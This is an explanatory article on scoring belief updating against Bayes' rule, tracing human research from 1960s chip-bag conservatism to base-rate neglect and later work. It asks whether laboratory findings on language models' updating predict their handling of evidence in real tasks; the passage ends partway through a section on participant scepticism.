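# Whether laboratory findings about language model belief updating transfer to deployed reasoning

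## Belief updating and how it is scored

Belief updating is the revision of a probability in response to new evidence, as when a doctor receives a test result. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this when people ask them to forecast events, reconsider an answer after an objection, or decide which experiment to run next. Researchers have tried to measure how well models handle evidence, mostly with small controlled problems borrowed from experiments on people. In some of these tests, models change their stated probabilities too little, and in others they change them too much. The question of transfer is whether either finding predicts how models treat evidence in real work. Answering it requires first defining "too little" and "too much".

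### Bayes' rule in odds form

The yardstick is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory. It takes two inputs. The prior is the probability a reasoner gives a claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The output is the posterior, the probability the claim deserves afterwards. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it, so that 50% is odds of 1 and 80% is odds of 4:

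posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose a factory scanner flags 80% of faulty parts and 20% of sound ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4. If half of all parts are faulty, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 4 to 1, and a flagged part has an 80% chance of being faulty. If only one part in ten is faulty, the prior odds are 1 to 9, the posterior odds are 4 to 9, and the chance is 31%. Counting parts gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 parts, the scanner flags 80 of the 100 faulty ones and 180 of the 900 sound ones, so 80 of the 260 flagged parts are faulty.

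The log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio, so a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log odds wherever the belief started. The change in percentage points, however, depends on the starting belief. A likelihood ratio of 4 should raise a belief by 30 points from 50%, by 21 points from 10%, and by 7 points from 90%. Errors measured in percentage points are therefore misleading. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) points out that overshooting by ten points is a large mistake when the correct move is five points and a small one when it is forty.

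### Grether's two weights

People depart from Bayes' rule in more than one way, and a single score cannot tell the ways apart. Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, tested the psychologists' claim that people ignore prior information, and he stated it in terms of a more general model. In the form that economists now use, the model puts a separate weight on each input:

log posterior odds = (prior weight × log prior odds) + (evidence weight × log likelihood ratio)

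A Bayesian gives both the prior and the evidence a weight of 1. A reasoner with an evidence weight below 1 treats evidence as weaker than it is. A prior weight below 1 is called base-rate neglect, where the base rate is the share of cases in which a claim like this one is true. The equation is linear, so a researcher who knows the true prior and the true likelihood ratio can estimate both weights with an ordinary regression.

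For example, a reasoner might have an evidence weight of 0.8 and a prior weight of 0.4, and receive evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The low prior weight is plausible because Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, fitted a closely related equation to language models and measured prior weights between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems.

| Prior | Bayes' rule gives | This reasoner reaches | Apparent error |
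|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 75% | Too cautious |
| 10% | 31% | 56% | Far too excitable |
| 90% | 97% | 88% | Moves the wrong way |

The weights act as exponents on the odds. In every row, the evidence multiplies the odds by 4 to the power 0.8, or about 3.0. At a prior of 50% the odds are 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so the prior weight has no effect and the result reflects only the mild discount on the evidence. At a prior of 10%, the odds of 1 to 9 should keep the belief low, but the exponent of 0.4 raises them from 0.11 to 0.42, and the evidence then raises them to 1.26, or 56%. At a prior of 90%, the same exponent reduces the odds from 9 to 2.4. The evidence raises them only to 7.3, so the belief ends lower than it began even though the evidence supported it.

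The same fixed rule therefore looks conservative, excessive or perverse depending only on the prior the experimenter chose. With a prior of about 39%, the experimenter would find no error, because the reasoner and Bayes' rule both give 72%.

People do behave as the last row describes. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a long review of experiments on people, describes a problem in which participants started from a 90% prior and saw ten signals, seven of them favourable. Their median answer was 85%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 98%.

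Benjamin also treats the two weights as descriptions of what people did in a given kind of problem, not as fixed traits of a person. Much of his review concerns how the weights shift when the problem changes. The same caution applies to models. Kawada and Kellis found that the prior weight depends on the combination of model and subject area, and that neither the model alone nor its size determines it. A weight measured in one laboratory task is therefore a weak basis for predicting the weight in another setting, even another laboratory task.

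### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The belief moved too far", "the reasoner overweighted the evidence" and "the reasoner underweighted the prior" sound like versions of one complaint. Only the claim about movement concerns where the belief ended up. von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, define it geometrically. A reasoner over-updates if the correct posterior lies between the prior and the belief it reaches, and under-updates if the belief it reaches lies between the prior and the correct posterior. (The fall from 90% to 88% fits neither definition.)

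How far a belief moved doesn't show how much weight the reasoner gave to the prior or the evidence. In the 10% row, the reasoner overshoots by 25 points even though it underweights the evidence. The whole overshoot comes from neglecting the prior, so advising the reasoner to trust the scanner less would address the wrong error.

The two faults can also occur together. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimated a prior weight of 0.681 and an evidence weight of 2.196 in the same human participants, who neglected their priors and read far too much into the evidence. A reasoner who gives both prior and evidence a weight of 0.5 keeps them in the right proportion but still gets the wrong answer, reaching 67% instead of 80% from an even prior, and 40% instead of 31% from a prior of 10%.

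Psychologists in the 1960s typically scored belief updating with the accuracy ratio, which is a participant's log posterior odds divided by the correct log posterior odds. Benjamin notes that this ratio mixes the two weights whenever the prior is not 50%. The reasoner in the table would score 0.80 from a prior of 50%, 0.55 from 90% and −0.28 from 10%, even though it updates the same way each time. Benjamin thinks that whether people update too much or too little is "the wrong question", and that the useful question is when they do each.

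The direction of the error still affects how much a reasoner can lose. In von Beringe and Whitmeyer's model, an adversary who knows the updating rule and offers bets can inflict unlimited expected losses on a reasoner who overreacts, but can extract nothing from one who underreacts.

### What "belief" means for a language model

Most of this research uses the word "belief" without any claim about inner states. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, define a model's beliefs as the probability estimates it gives when asked. Other researchers look at the probabilities the model assigns to its next words. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) defines a prior as the probability of finishing "My favourite author is" with one name rather than another. Others infer the belief from a choice the model makes.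 Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, showed ChatGPT balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and asked which cage they came from.

These readings can disagree, and some can reveal more error than others. A choice shows only which side of 50% a belief falls on. In a choice task, the reasoner from the table would give the Bayesian answer from priors of 50% and 90%, because its beliefs of 75% and 88% lead to the same choice as the Bayesian 80% and 97%. Its error would show only from the 10% prior, where its belief and the Bayesian one fall on opposite sides of 50%.

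A model's reported percentage may have no connection to anything else the model does. Two groups have tested this. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and then, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability made it easier to predict the true diagnosis, so the models' decisions drew on information that their stated probabilities left out. This gap was small for the strongest models.

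Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three settings: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They then tested whether one hidden number per case could explain all 16 answers. This worked well for highly capable models and much less well for weaker ones. For the highly capable models, about 80 to 95% of the time, the hidden number correctly ranked answers that had not been used to estimate it. At least in settings like these, a strong model's stated probability is therefore a fair guide to what it will decide, whether or not the model really has beliefs.

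A probability does not show how much evidence a belief is worth, however. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates this from what the belief predicts now. Someone who starts with no view about a coin's bias should expect heads with probability 50% after one head in two tosses, and also after twenty heads in forty. One more head should move the first forecast to 60% but the second only to 51%. A scorer needs only the prior probability when a task offers two rival claims and known likelihoods, but when the unknown is a rate, two models that report the same prior may be right to update by different amounts.

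### Laboratory tasks and deployed reasoning

In a laboratory task, the experimenter fixes the evidence and usually knows the correct posterior. In a typical example from Mu and colleagues, the task states how many balls of each colour are in each cage and how likely each cage was to be picked, so the posterior can be calculated. Deployed reasoning is a model's use of evidence in real work, where the correct posterior is usually unknown. The two settings differ in several ways at once.

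Laboratory tasks and deployed systems can differ in where the likelihoods come from. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a formal model fixes the probability of each experimental outcome under each hypothesis, so the correct belief after every step can be calculated. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that forecasts real events. In one version, a language model estimates the likelihood ratio and may get it wrong, which is a source of error that the laboratory task removes. A model that applies Bayes' rule perfectly but judges a likelihood ratio of 4 to be 1.5 will go from 50% to 60% instead of 80%. An observer who sees only the two probabilities could not distinguish it from a model that uses the correct ratio but has an evidence weight of about 0.3. Laboratory findings about how models combine given likelihoods are not evidence of how well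 they estimate likelihoods themselves.

Outside the laboratory, evidence also comes from different sources. Kawada and Kellis list tools, document retrieval, other AI agents and users, and they stress that this evidence reaches a model that already leans towards some answers. In their example, a faulty calculator returns 137 for the sum 4 × 28 + 15, when the answer is 127. How far the model should shift depends on how often the calculator errs and which errors it tends to make, and in ordinary use nobody states either. Their experiments are also controlled tests, but they show which part of Grether's equation still applies when the evidence is not drawn from a bingo cage. The correct prior weight is still 1 whatever the source, but the evidence weight has no known correct value unless someone can say how strong the evidence was.

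The amount of evidence also differs. A laboratory task may offer a single draw or a handful of independent ones, while a forecaster may read dozens of articles that repeat each other. Two reports with a likelihood ratio of 4 each should raise an even prior to 94% if they are independent, but only to 80% if one copies the other. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a correction that raises each likelihood ratio to a power below 1, to avoid counting shared information twice. This power is an evidence weight, and a scorer who assumed independent evidence would mark a weight below 1 as an error even though it is appropriate when reports share information.

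Finally, the scorer may not know the correct answer. Mu and colleagues offer their cages as a stand-in for medical diagnosis, but concede that most real cases have no objective measure of the correct diagnosis, so studies rely on panels of physicians. Atwell and colleagues use a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. They ask a model for its prior and likelihoods, calculate the posterior these imply, and compare it with the posterior the model states. However, a model with absurd likelihoods can pass this test if its stated posterior is consistent with them.

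Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, score updates against outcomes instead. They show models up to 16 published biological results, one at a time, and ask after each how likely a related hypothesis is to hold. No one knows the right probability, but the result of the direct experiment is on record, so across many cases they can check whether a jump in a model's log odds goes with an equal jump in how often the hypothesis proved correct. A slope of 1 means that updates are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means that they are too large. Because the comparison holds the starting belief roughly constant, the slope reflects the evidence weight more than the prior weight. The slope and the evidence weight are inversely related, so an evidence weight of 0.8 should appear as a slope of about 1.25. Erratic updates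 would also pull the slope below 1, so a low slope need not mean that a model consistently overrates evidence.

Another test, which needs neither likelihoods nor outcomes, relies on the principle that a rational reasoner cannot predict the direction of its own next revision. If it could, it should already have revised. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied this idea to models searching for good experimental conditions, inferring their beliefs both from their written reasoning and from the experiments they proposed. By both measures, the models overreacted to new data, but this result alone does not show whether they gave too much weight to the new data or too little weight to their priors.

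## How conservatism gave way to base-rate neglect in human experiments

In the 1960s, psychologists who studied belief updating found that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but by too little, which they called conservatism. In the 1970s, psychologists reported nearly the opposite, base-rate neglect, and the standard example was a person who jumps to a conclusion from a single piece of evidence. Most of this change came from researchers' choice of problems.

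### Bags of poker chips

Ward Edwards, who had helped introduce psychologists to Bayesian statistics, began this work with his student Larry Phillips in the mid-1960s. In 1968 he gave what became the standard example. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. What is the chance that this is the mostly red bag?

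Edwards reported that most people's intuitive answer is about 70 or 80%, but Bayes' rule gives 97%. Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 and each blue chip cancels one red, which leaves four red chips and odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. A single red chip would justify an answer of 70%. In Grether's equation, answers of 70 to 80% imply an evidence weight between 0.25 and 0.41.

The example was hypothetical, but in dozens of experiments researchers drew chips or balls in front of participants, who usually under-updated. Benjamin pooled the problems of this kind in which both bags were equally likely at the start. The average evidence weight was 0.20 overall and 0.38 in the experiments that paid participants for accuracy.

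Phillips and Edwards (1966) described this behaviour with an evidence weight below 1 and assumed that people use the prior correctly. In a handbook chapter on judgment, McKenzie describes the 1960s view as being that people mostly behave as normative models prescribe, and that a simple adjustment to Bayes' rule accounts for the shortfall.

### Misperception, misaggregation and response bias

Researchers disagreed about where the shortfall came from, and three explanations competed.

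According to the misperception account, people reason consistently but from the wrong likelihoods, because they misjudge which samples each bag would produce. Someone who thinks that a mostly blue bag often yields eight reds in twelve draws will treat such a sample as weak evidence. Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards (1968) tested this on 24 undergraduates. They collected posteriors in 57 problems with samples of three, five or eight draws, then asked how probable each possible sample was. The estimates were nearly correct for three draws but too evenly spread for five and especially for eight. Applying Bayes' rule to these mistaken estimates nearly reproduced the participants' own posteriors, except for some very lopsided samples.

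Misperception does not easily explain conservatism after a single draw, because a participant who knows that 70% of the chips are red presumably also knows that the next chip has a 70% chance of being red. Yet Benjamin finds an average evidence weight of 0.70 after one draw, or 0.86 when participants are paid for accuracy. Both weights are below 1, though the shortfall is smaller than for large samples.

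Edwards favoured misaggregation, the explanation that people understand each piece of evidence but fail to combine the pieces correctly. If so, larger samples should produce larger shortfalls, and they do. Edwards also had evidence from tasks in which participants supplied the likelihoods themselves. For example, they estimated how probable various reconnaissance reports would be if war were impending and if it were not. They then saw some reports and updated by less than their own estimates required. Benjamin doubts that this settles the matter, because participants may have been unsure of their estimates, and because the researchers calculated the correct posterior as if the reports were independent, usually without checking whether participants thought so. The same doubt applies to Atwell and colleagues' method for language models, which also compares a stated posterior with stated likelihoods.

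The response-bias explanation attributes conservatism to how people report their beliefs. DuCharme (1970) argued that people avoid extreme beliefs, or at least avoid reporting them. In his experiments, participants matched Bayes' rule closely when the correct odds were moderate and fell short only when the odds were long, even after a single observation. Phillips and Edwards had also found that people give less extreme answers when they respond in probabilities than in odds.

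Benjamin sees evidence for all three explanations and thinks nobody has yet separated them properly. Outside the laboratory, misperceived likelihoods would distort almost any use of evidence, but a reluctance to write "97%" might not affect a person's decisions.

### Engineers, lawyers and taxis

Amos Tversky had trained under Edwards. Daniel Kahneman later recalled inviting Tversky to lecture to a graduate class at the Hebrew University in 1968–69, and Tversky presented the work on conservatism. Kahneman was sceptical, partly because he saw people jump to conclusions from little data every day. Their long collaboration grew out of that disagreement.

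In one of their first joint papers, in 1972, they used the earlier kind of problem but varied how much evidence participants saw. In one deck, two thirds of the cards had one mark and a third had another, and in a second deck the proportions were reversed. Different groups saw samples of different sizes, but two thirds of the cards in every sample favoured the first deck. The last column below gives the evidence weight that each median answer implies.

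| Cards for and against the first deck | Bayes' rule gives | Median answer | Implied evidence weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 and 4 | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 40 and 20 | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

All three answers are too low, which by the standards of the 1960s meant more conservatism. But to Kahneman and Tversky, the nearly constant answers suggested that participants were matching the proportion in the sample and ignoring its size. The evidence weight fell ninefold while the answers barely changed, so it was not measuring a steady habit of discounting evidence. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that "man is apparently not a conservative Bayesian; he is not Bayesian at all". Later experiments found some sensitivity to sample size, so this result is extreme, but the proportion usually has much more influence than it should.

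Kahneman and Tversky explained this with the representativeness heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people judge probability by resemblance to a typical case. Resemblance doesn't depend on sample size or base rates, and in 1973 they tested directly whether people neglect base rates. Participants read a short description of a man called Jack, who is careful and ambitious, has no interest in politics, and enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and then estimated the probability that he was an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group heard that the description came at random from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other heard that the set had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

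The correct probability that Jack is an engineer is unknown, because nobody knows the likelihood ratio for details such as his fondness for puzzles. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem. Both read the same description, so the likelihood ratio cancels, and the odds given by the group told there were 70 engineers should be about 5.4 times those given by the group told there were 30. Averaged over Jack and four similar descriptions, the groups' answers were 55% and 50%, an odds ratio of only 1.2. If 50% was right for the group told there were 30 engineers, the other group should have said 84%. The two answers imply a prior weight of about 0.12.

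Participants understood the base rates, since they gave them as their answers when they had no description. When they read about Dick, a well-liked man of high ability whose description favoured neither profession, the median answer in both groups was 50%. Replications with uninformative descriptions gave mixed results, but Troutman and Shanteau (1977) found a similar effect with beads drawn from boxes. After two informative beads, the average belief in the likelier box was 69.9%. The experimenter then made a "draw" of no beads and asked again, and the average fell to 66.9%. Being asked to update seems to weaken the prior even without new evidence.

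In the cab problem, which Kahneman and Tversky also devised in 1972, participants are given every number they need. In a city, 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness identifies it as Green. Tests show that the witness names the correct colour 80% of the time under such conditions. The prior odds for Green are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the posterior probability that the cab was Green is 41%. When Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high school graduates, in work published in 1980, about 10% of them came close to this figure. The most common answer, from 36%, was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and implies that they gave the prior no weight.

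### Objections to the base-rate problems

Critics questioned whether 41% was the only defensible answer. In an objection McKenzie describes, Birnbaum (1983) argued that the court presumably tested the witness on equal numbers of each colour, but on the street one colour is rare. A witness who knows this would name the rare colour only when fairly sure, so the identification would deserve more trust. For a witness who maximises correct identifications, Birnbaum calculated a posterior of 82%, almost exactly the typical answer. His point was that the "correct" answer depends on an unstated assumption about the witness. He did not suggest that participants had reasoned this way, and few can have. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) raised the related objection that no accepted rule determines which population the base rate should come from. Cabs that operate in the city and cabs that operate at night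 might give different figures.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. When Tversky and Kahneman told participants that Blue cabs were involved in 85% of the city's cab *accidents*, neglect fell sharply, apparently because the figure now seemed to bear on the cause of this accident. In one of Bar-Hillel's versions, the witness did not see the cab but heard an intercom in it, and 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs had intercoms. Neglect largely disappeared, although the arithmetic was the same. Bar-Hillel explained this by relevance, arguing that people set aside a general statistic when they have evidence that seems more specific to the case, but use it when the other evidence is equally general.

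Gerd Gigerenzer made the broadest attack, arguing that people handle counts much better than probabilities and that many of the famous errors shrink when a problem uses counts. In 100 accidents like the one in the cab problem, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Green cabs Green and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Blue cabs Green, so 12 of the 29 "Green" reports would be right. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) also varied the procedure of the engineer–lawyer experiment, including whether participants could see that the descriptions really were drawn at random, and found neglect under some conditions but not others. Gigerenzer also objected that representativeness is too vague to predict when an error will occur, so it can explain almost any result afterwards.

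In their 1996 reply, Kahneman and Tversky accepted that presenting information as counts reduces the errors, a point they had anticipated in 1983, but maintained that the errors largely persist. Later evidence on base rates mostly supports them. Barbey and Sloman's 2007 review concluded that counts weaken base-rate neglect without eliminating it. Extensive training with feedback also reduces it only partly.

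Jonathan Koehler's 1996 critique disputed the stronger claim that people ignore base rates altogether. In most of the experiments he reviewed, people gave base rates less weight than Bayes' rule requires, but the weight was well above zero. He seems to have been right about this, and the textbook version of the cab problem overstates the error.

Making a problem more realistic does not change the results in a consistent direction. Benjamin cites an experiment in which accounting students under-updated less when the problem was about accounting instead of chips, and a market experiment in which base-rate neglect was stronger when the problem was about stocks instead of balls and urns. Professional training does not necessarily reduce base-rate neglect. Law students given the cab problem neglected the base rate about as much as other undergraduates.

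### What had changed in the tasks

Psychologists lost interest in the chip results in the 1970s, though no experiment that decade showed them to be wrong. Edwards turned to designing computer programs that would apply Bayes' rule for people, and after 1973 short stories about people and accidents replaced bags of chips in experiments. The break with the earlier research was so complete that when the economist David Grether returned to drawing balls from urns in 1980, his paper did not mention the psychology studies. Grether told Benjamin that early drafts had cited them and that, as he remembers, a referee asked him to remove the references.

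The problems behind the two verdicts differ in several ways at once.

| Feature | Typical chip problem | Engineer–lawyer problem | Cab problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Even | 30% or 70% | 15% |
| Evidence | Abstract draws | Description of a person | A witness's report |
| Amount | Often many draws | One description | One report |
| Likelihoods | Calculable from the contents of the bags | Unknown | Stated |
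| Typical finding | Too little movement | Too little use of the prior | Too much movement |

The prior matters most because a problem with two equally likely bags cannot reveal base-rate neglect, however severe. At even odds, the weight people give the prior has no effect on the answer. In the cab problem, the prior is lopsided and the evidence points against it, so neglecting the prior looks like overreacting to the witness.

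People can therefore show conservatism and base-rate neglect at once, and they do in the chip experiments with uneven priors. Benjamin estimates an average prior weight of 0.60 in those experiments, or 0.43 where participants were paid for accuracy. Phillips and Edwards had found the same pattern in their first experiment in 1966, but hardly anyone followed it up.

Those averages are enough to make the same person look conservative in one task and neglectful of base rates in another. A person might have an evidence weight of 0.70, the average for a single draw, and a prior weight of 0.60. Given two equally likely bags and one chip with a likelihood ratio of 4, this person answers 73% when the correct answer is 80%, and looks conservative. The cab problem has the same likelihood ratio, but there the person answers 48% when the correct answer is 41%, and seems to neglect the base rate. The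 averages do not explain why many participants answered 80%, so the story about the witness must have weakened the prior more than chips do.

The number of observations can again change whether people overreact or underreact. Base-rate neglect makes people overreact when one signal contradicts a strong prior, but it leaves them too uncertain after a long run of signals that agree. Suppose that someone with a prior weight of 0.60 gives full weight to every new signal, and that each signal has a likelihood ratio of 4 and points the same way. Earlier evidence becomes part of the prior, so each update discounts it again. The odds can never rise above 32 to 1, or 97%, while a Bayesian who started from 50% would pass that level at the third signal.

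### Strength and weight

Griffin and Tversky proposed in 1992 that one process causes both kinds of error. People form an impression from the *strength* of the evidence, meaning how striking it is, and then adjust too little for its *weight*, meaning how reliable it is. (This differs from the fitted evidence weight, which describes the reasoner rather than the evidence.) In a sample of coin spins, strength is the proportion of heads and weight is the number of spins. A vivid letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength and low weight, so the theory predicts that readers will rely on it too much.

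Their test used twelve problems with 3 to 33 signals. The samples included 3 favourable signals out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17. Each has three more favourable signals than unfavourable ones, so a Bayesian gives the same answer to all four. Participants' median answers became less extreme as the samples grew. This is also good evidence that response bias does not fully explain conservatism, since a dislike of extreme answers would have affected all four equally.

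Griffin and Tversky estimated how strongly sample proportion and sample size moved people's answers, on a scale where a Bayesian scores 1 on both. The estimates were 0.81 for proportion and 0.31 for sample size. Benjamin could not reproduce those exact figures from the published medians, but his pooled data give similar ones, 0.85 and 0.41. Griffin and Tversky's theory is that people notice the weight of evidence but adjust for it too little, which also covers base-rate neglect if base rates count as weight.

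The evidence is weaker for Griffin and Tversky's account of when people update too much. Their participants updated too much with samples of 3 and 5 and too little with samples of 9 or more. Most other experiments have not found that people generally update too much on small samples. Antoniou and colleagues replicated the study and, after adjusting for participants' attitudes to risk, found that they updated too little at every sample size.

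Another of Griffin and Tversky's experiments has held up better. Participants judged which of two sources had produced a sample containing 7, 8, 9 or 10 favourable signals. In one version the sources were easy to tell apart, because they gave favourable signals 60% and 25% of the time. In the other, the rates were 60% and 50%.

| Favourable signals | 60% against 25%: median answer | Bayes' rule | 60% against 50%: median answer | Bayes' rule |
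|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60% | 95% | 55% | 54% |
| 8 | 70% | 98% | 66% | 64% |
| 9 | 80% | 99.8% | 75% | 72% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | 85% | 80% |

Participants gave nearly the same answers in both versions, although the evidence was far stronger in one. Their answers were therefore well below the value given by Bayes' rule in one version and slightly above it in the other.

### Weak and strong signals

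Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, turned this into a general claim. They noticed that the experiments showing under-updating had hardly tested weak evidence. Benjamin's survey lists more than 500 sets of experimental conditions with symmetric signals, and none used a signal that was correct less than 60% of the time.

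Their own experiment used a green and a purple deck, equally likely at the start, and a single card. Across 16 signal strengths, the correct posterior ran from barely above 50% to about 95%. The 500 participants over-updated when it was below 60% and under-updated when it was above about 67%, with a crossover at 64%. They treated the very weakest signals as roughly twice as strong as they were. A simple curve fits the averages:

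perceived log likelihood ratio = 0.88 × (true log likelihood ratio)^0.76

By this formula, a signal that should move a belief from 50% to 55% moves it to 56.5%, and one that should move it to 90% moves it to only 83%. Augenblick and colleagues argue that people have only a rough sense of how informative a signal is, so their estimates shift towards the strength they think is typical. Consistent with this, participants who did better on a short reasoning test made smaller errors in both directions, and errors shrank with practice. Participants also misjudged signals when buying them. Most bought weak signals that cost more than they were worth, and 81% bought too few of the strongest ones.

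They then looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, where nobody knows the correct posterior. Their method relies on the fact that Bayesians should, on average, become more certain as they change their minds. They measured movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty by p × (1 − p). For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever process generates the news. If a probability rises three points and then falls three, it has moved but uncertainty is unchanged, and too much movement of this kind is a sign of overreaction.

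The data were betting prices from more than 20,000 sports events and prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1996 to 2018. News is usually weak evidence about the outcome early on and much stronger evidence near the end, so the time remaining served as a stand-in for signal strength. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in a game and too little late. Option prices moved too much until about ten trading days before expiry, and too little after that.

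This is unusually good evidence of transfer, because the predicted relationship between signal strength and error held both in a card game and in markets with large sums at stake. The older laboratory finding that people under-update would have led to the wrong prediction for most of an option's life. The market evidence has limits, however. Option prices combine many people's beliefs and also reflect attitudes to risk, although adjusting for those attitudes changed little. Excess movement also doesn't show which of the two weights is wrong.

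### Asking for a forecast instead of a cause

All the explanations so far attribute the difference to the evidence or the prior. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, held both constant and changed only the question. Their 279 participants learned about a firm that was either good or bad. Its monthly share price growth varied randomly around an average of 100 if the firm was good and 0 if it was bad. After seeing one month's growth, participants either gave the probability that the firm was good or forecast the next month's growth.

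The two answers should be the same number. If the firm is good with probability 70%, its expected growth is 0.7 × 100, or 70. Participants had this formula in their instructions and had to pass a test on it, but their answers still went in opposite directions.

| | Moved too little | Moved too much | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the firm is good | 61% of answers | 24% | 14.3 |
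| Forecast of next month's growth | 40% | 54% | 32.7 |
| Correct answer | – | – | 23.3 |

Participants could convert a probability into a forecast when that was all they had to do, so arithmetic was not the obstacle. Showing them their own earlier probability while they made the forecast hardly narrowed the gap. They seem to have used a different shortcut for each question. When they judged what kind of firm it was, 30% of answers repeated the prior. When they forecast growth, 20% of answers were exactly 100 after good news or 0 after bad news, as if one month had settled the firm's type, and another 12% repeated the growth figure they had just seen.

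In the 2026 *Econometrica* version, Fan and colleagues argue that people choose a shortcut by similarity, using whichever number on the page most resembles the one they must supply. A growth figure resembles a growth forecast more than it resembles a probability. When the researchers reworded the question about the firm so that it also asked for an amount, more participants used the forecasting shortcuts and the gap narrowed.

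The difference between the two questions is more robust than the overreaction in forecasts. When Fan and colleagues dropped answers that fell outside the possible range or moved the wrong way, forecasts no longer overshot on average, though they still moved further than judgments about the firm. With a signal that could only be "up" or "down", as in the old chip experiments, both answers moved too little. On a comparable scale where the correct movement was 18.7, judgments about the firm moved 11.0 on average and forecasts moved 14.2.

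## Why the right answer depends on how the data were produced

In a chip experiment, the experimenter calculates the correct posterior knowing that chips are drawn randomly and independently and that nobody misreports a colour. These facts describe the data-generating process, or how the evidence was produced. A participant who assumes a different process can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still give a different answer. Several researchers have therefore argued that conservatism is a sensible habit that participants bring from settings where evidence is less trustworthy.

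### Habits from outside the laboratory

In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, Winkler and Murphy (1973) pointed out that drawing chips from a bag is simpler than most real problems but also less familiar, so participants may treat it like the problems they know. In ordinary life, separate reports often repeat one another and sources make mistakes. Situations also change as evidence arrives, so older evidence is a poorer guide to the present. These are all reasons to revise beliefs less than the same evidence would justify in a clean experiment.

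In *The importance of being conservative*, Navon (1978) proved mathematically that a reasoner who treats dependent evidence as independent, or doubtful evidence as reliable, is likely to reach odds that are too extreme. Since people rarely know how dependent or doubtful their evidence is, he suggested conservatism as a useful general correction.

Goldstein objected in 1979 that dependence can also make evidence stronger. For example, suppose one small bag holds seven red chips and three blue, and another holds three red and seven blue. If the experimenter puts the first chip back, two red draws have a likelihood ratio of 5.4 in favor of the mostly red bag. If the chip stays out, the ratio is 7, because removing a red chip reduces the chance of drawing another proportionally more in the mostly blue bag. Navon replied in *Statistical and metastatistical considerations in analysing the desirability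 of human Bayesian conservatism* that statistics alone cannot settle which kind of dependence is more common, and that the kind that weakens evidence is probably more typical. That seems right for news reports and second-hand opinions, but it is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

### The bag of chips with doubtful draws

In Edwards's example, people see eight red chips and four blue and usually put the probability that the bag is mostly red at 70 to 80% instead of 97%. Suppose a participant thinks 30% of the draws are uninformative, meaning they come up red half the time whichever bag is in use. The mostly red bag then yields red with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 64%, and the mostly blue bag with probability 36%. The likelihood ratio for each net red chip falls from 2.33 to 1.78, so with four net red chips the correction lowers the posterior from 97% to 91%.

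Suppose the participant also thinks the draws are redundant, like newspaper reports when half of them copy the other half. Four net red chips then count as two, and the posterior falls to 76%, which is within the range people gave. An experimenter who assumed clean draws would estimate this participant's evidence weight at 0.34, even though the participant applied Bayes' rule correctly.

The match is weak evidence that people reason this way, because the 30% and the half are invented and many other pairs of numbers would fit as well. The example does show that modest doubts can produce a large apparent error, and it suggests that this error should change direction when the real process changes. Someone who always treats 30% of draws as uninformative and never allows for redundancy will answer 91% in each row below.

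| Draws that really are uninformative | Correct posterior | Habitual answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 91% | Too little movement |
| 30% | 91% | 91% | Correct |
| 60% | 78% | 91% | Too much movement |

Early experiments gave this idea some support. Winkler and Murphy cite several in which researchers made the evidence dependent or unreliable, and participants often became less conservative or stopped being conservative. In another, participants judged samples of people's heights instead of chips and were only about half as conservative. The researchers suggested that people know more about the heights of men and women than about bags of chips.

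### Distrust of the experimenter

Participants may also doubt the particular experiment they are in. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, note that the draws in the classic experiments were often not random. The experimenter could feel which chip was which and pick the colour the design required. Participants who suspected this had good reason to discount what they saw.

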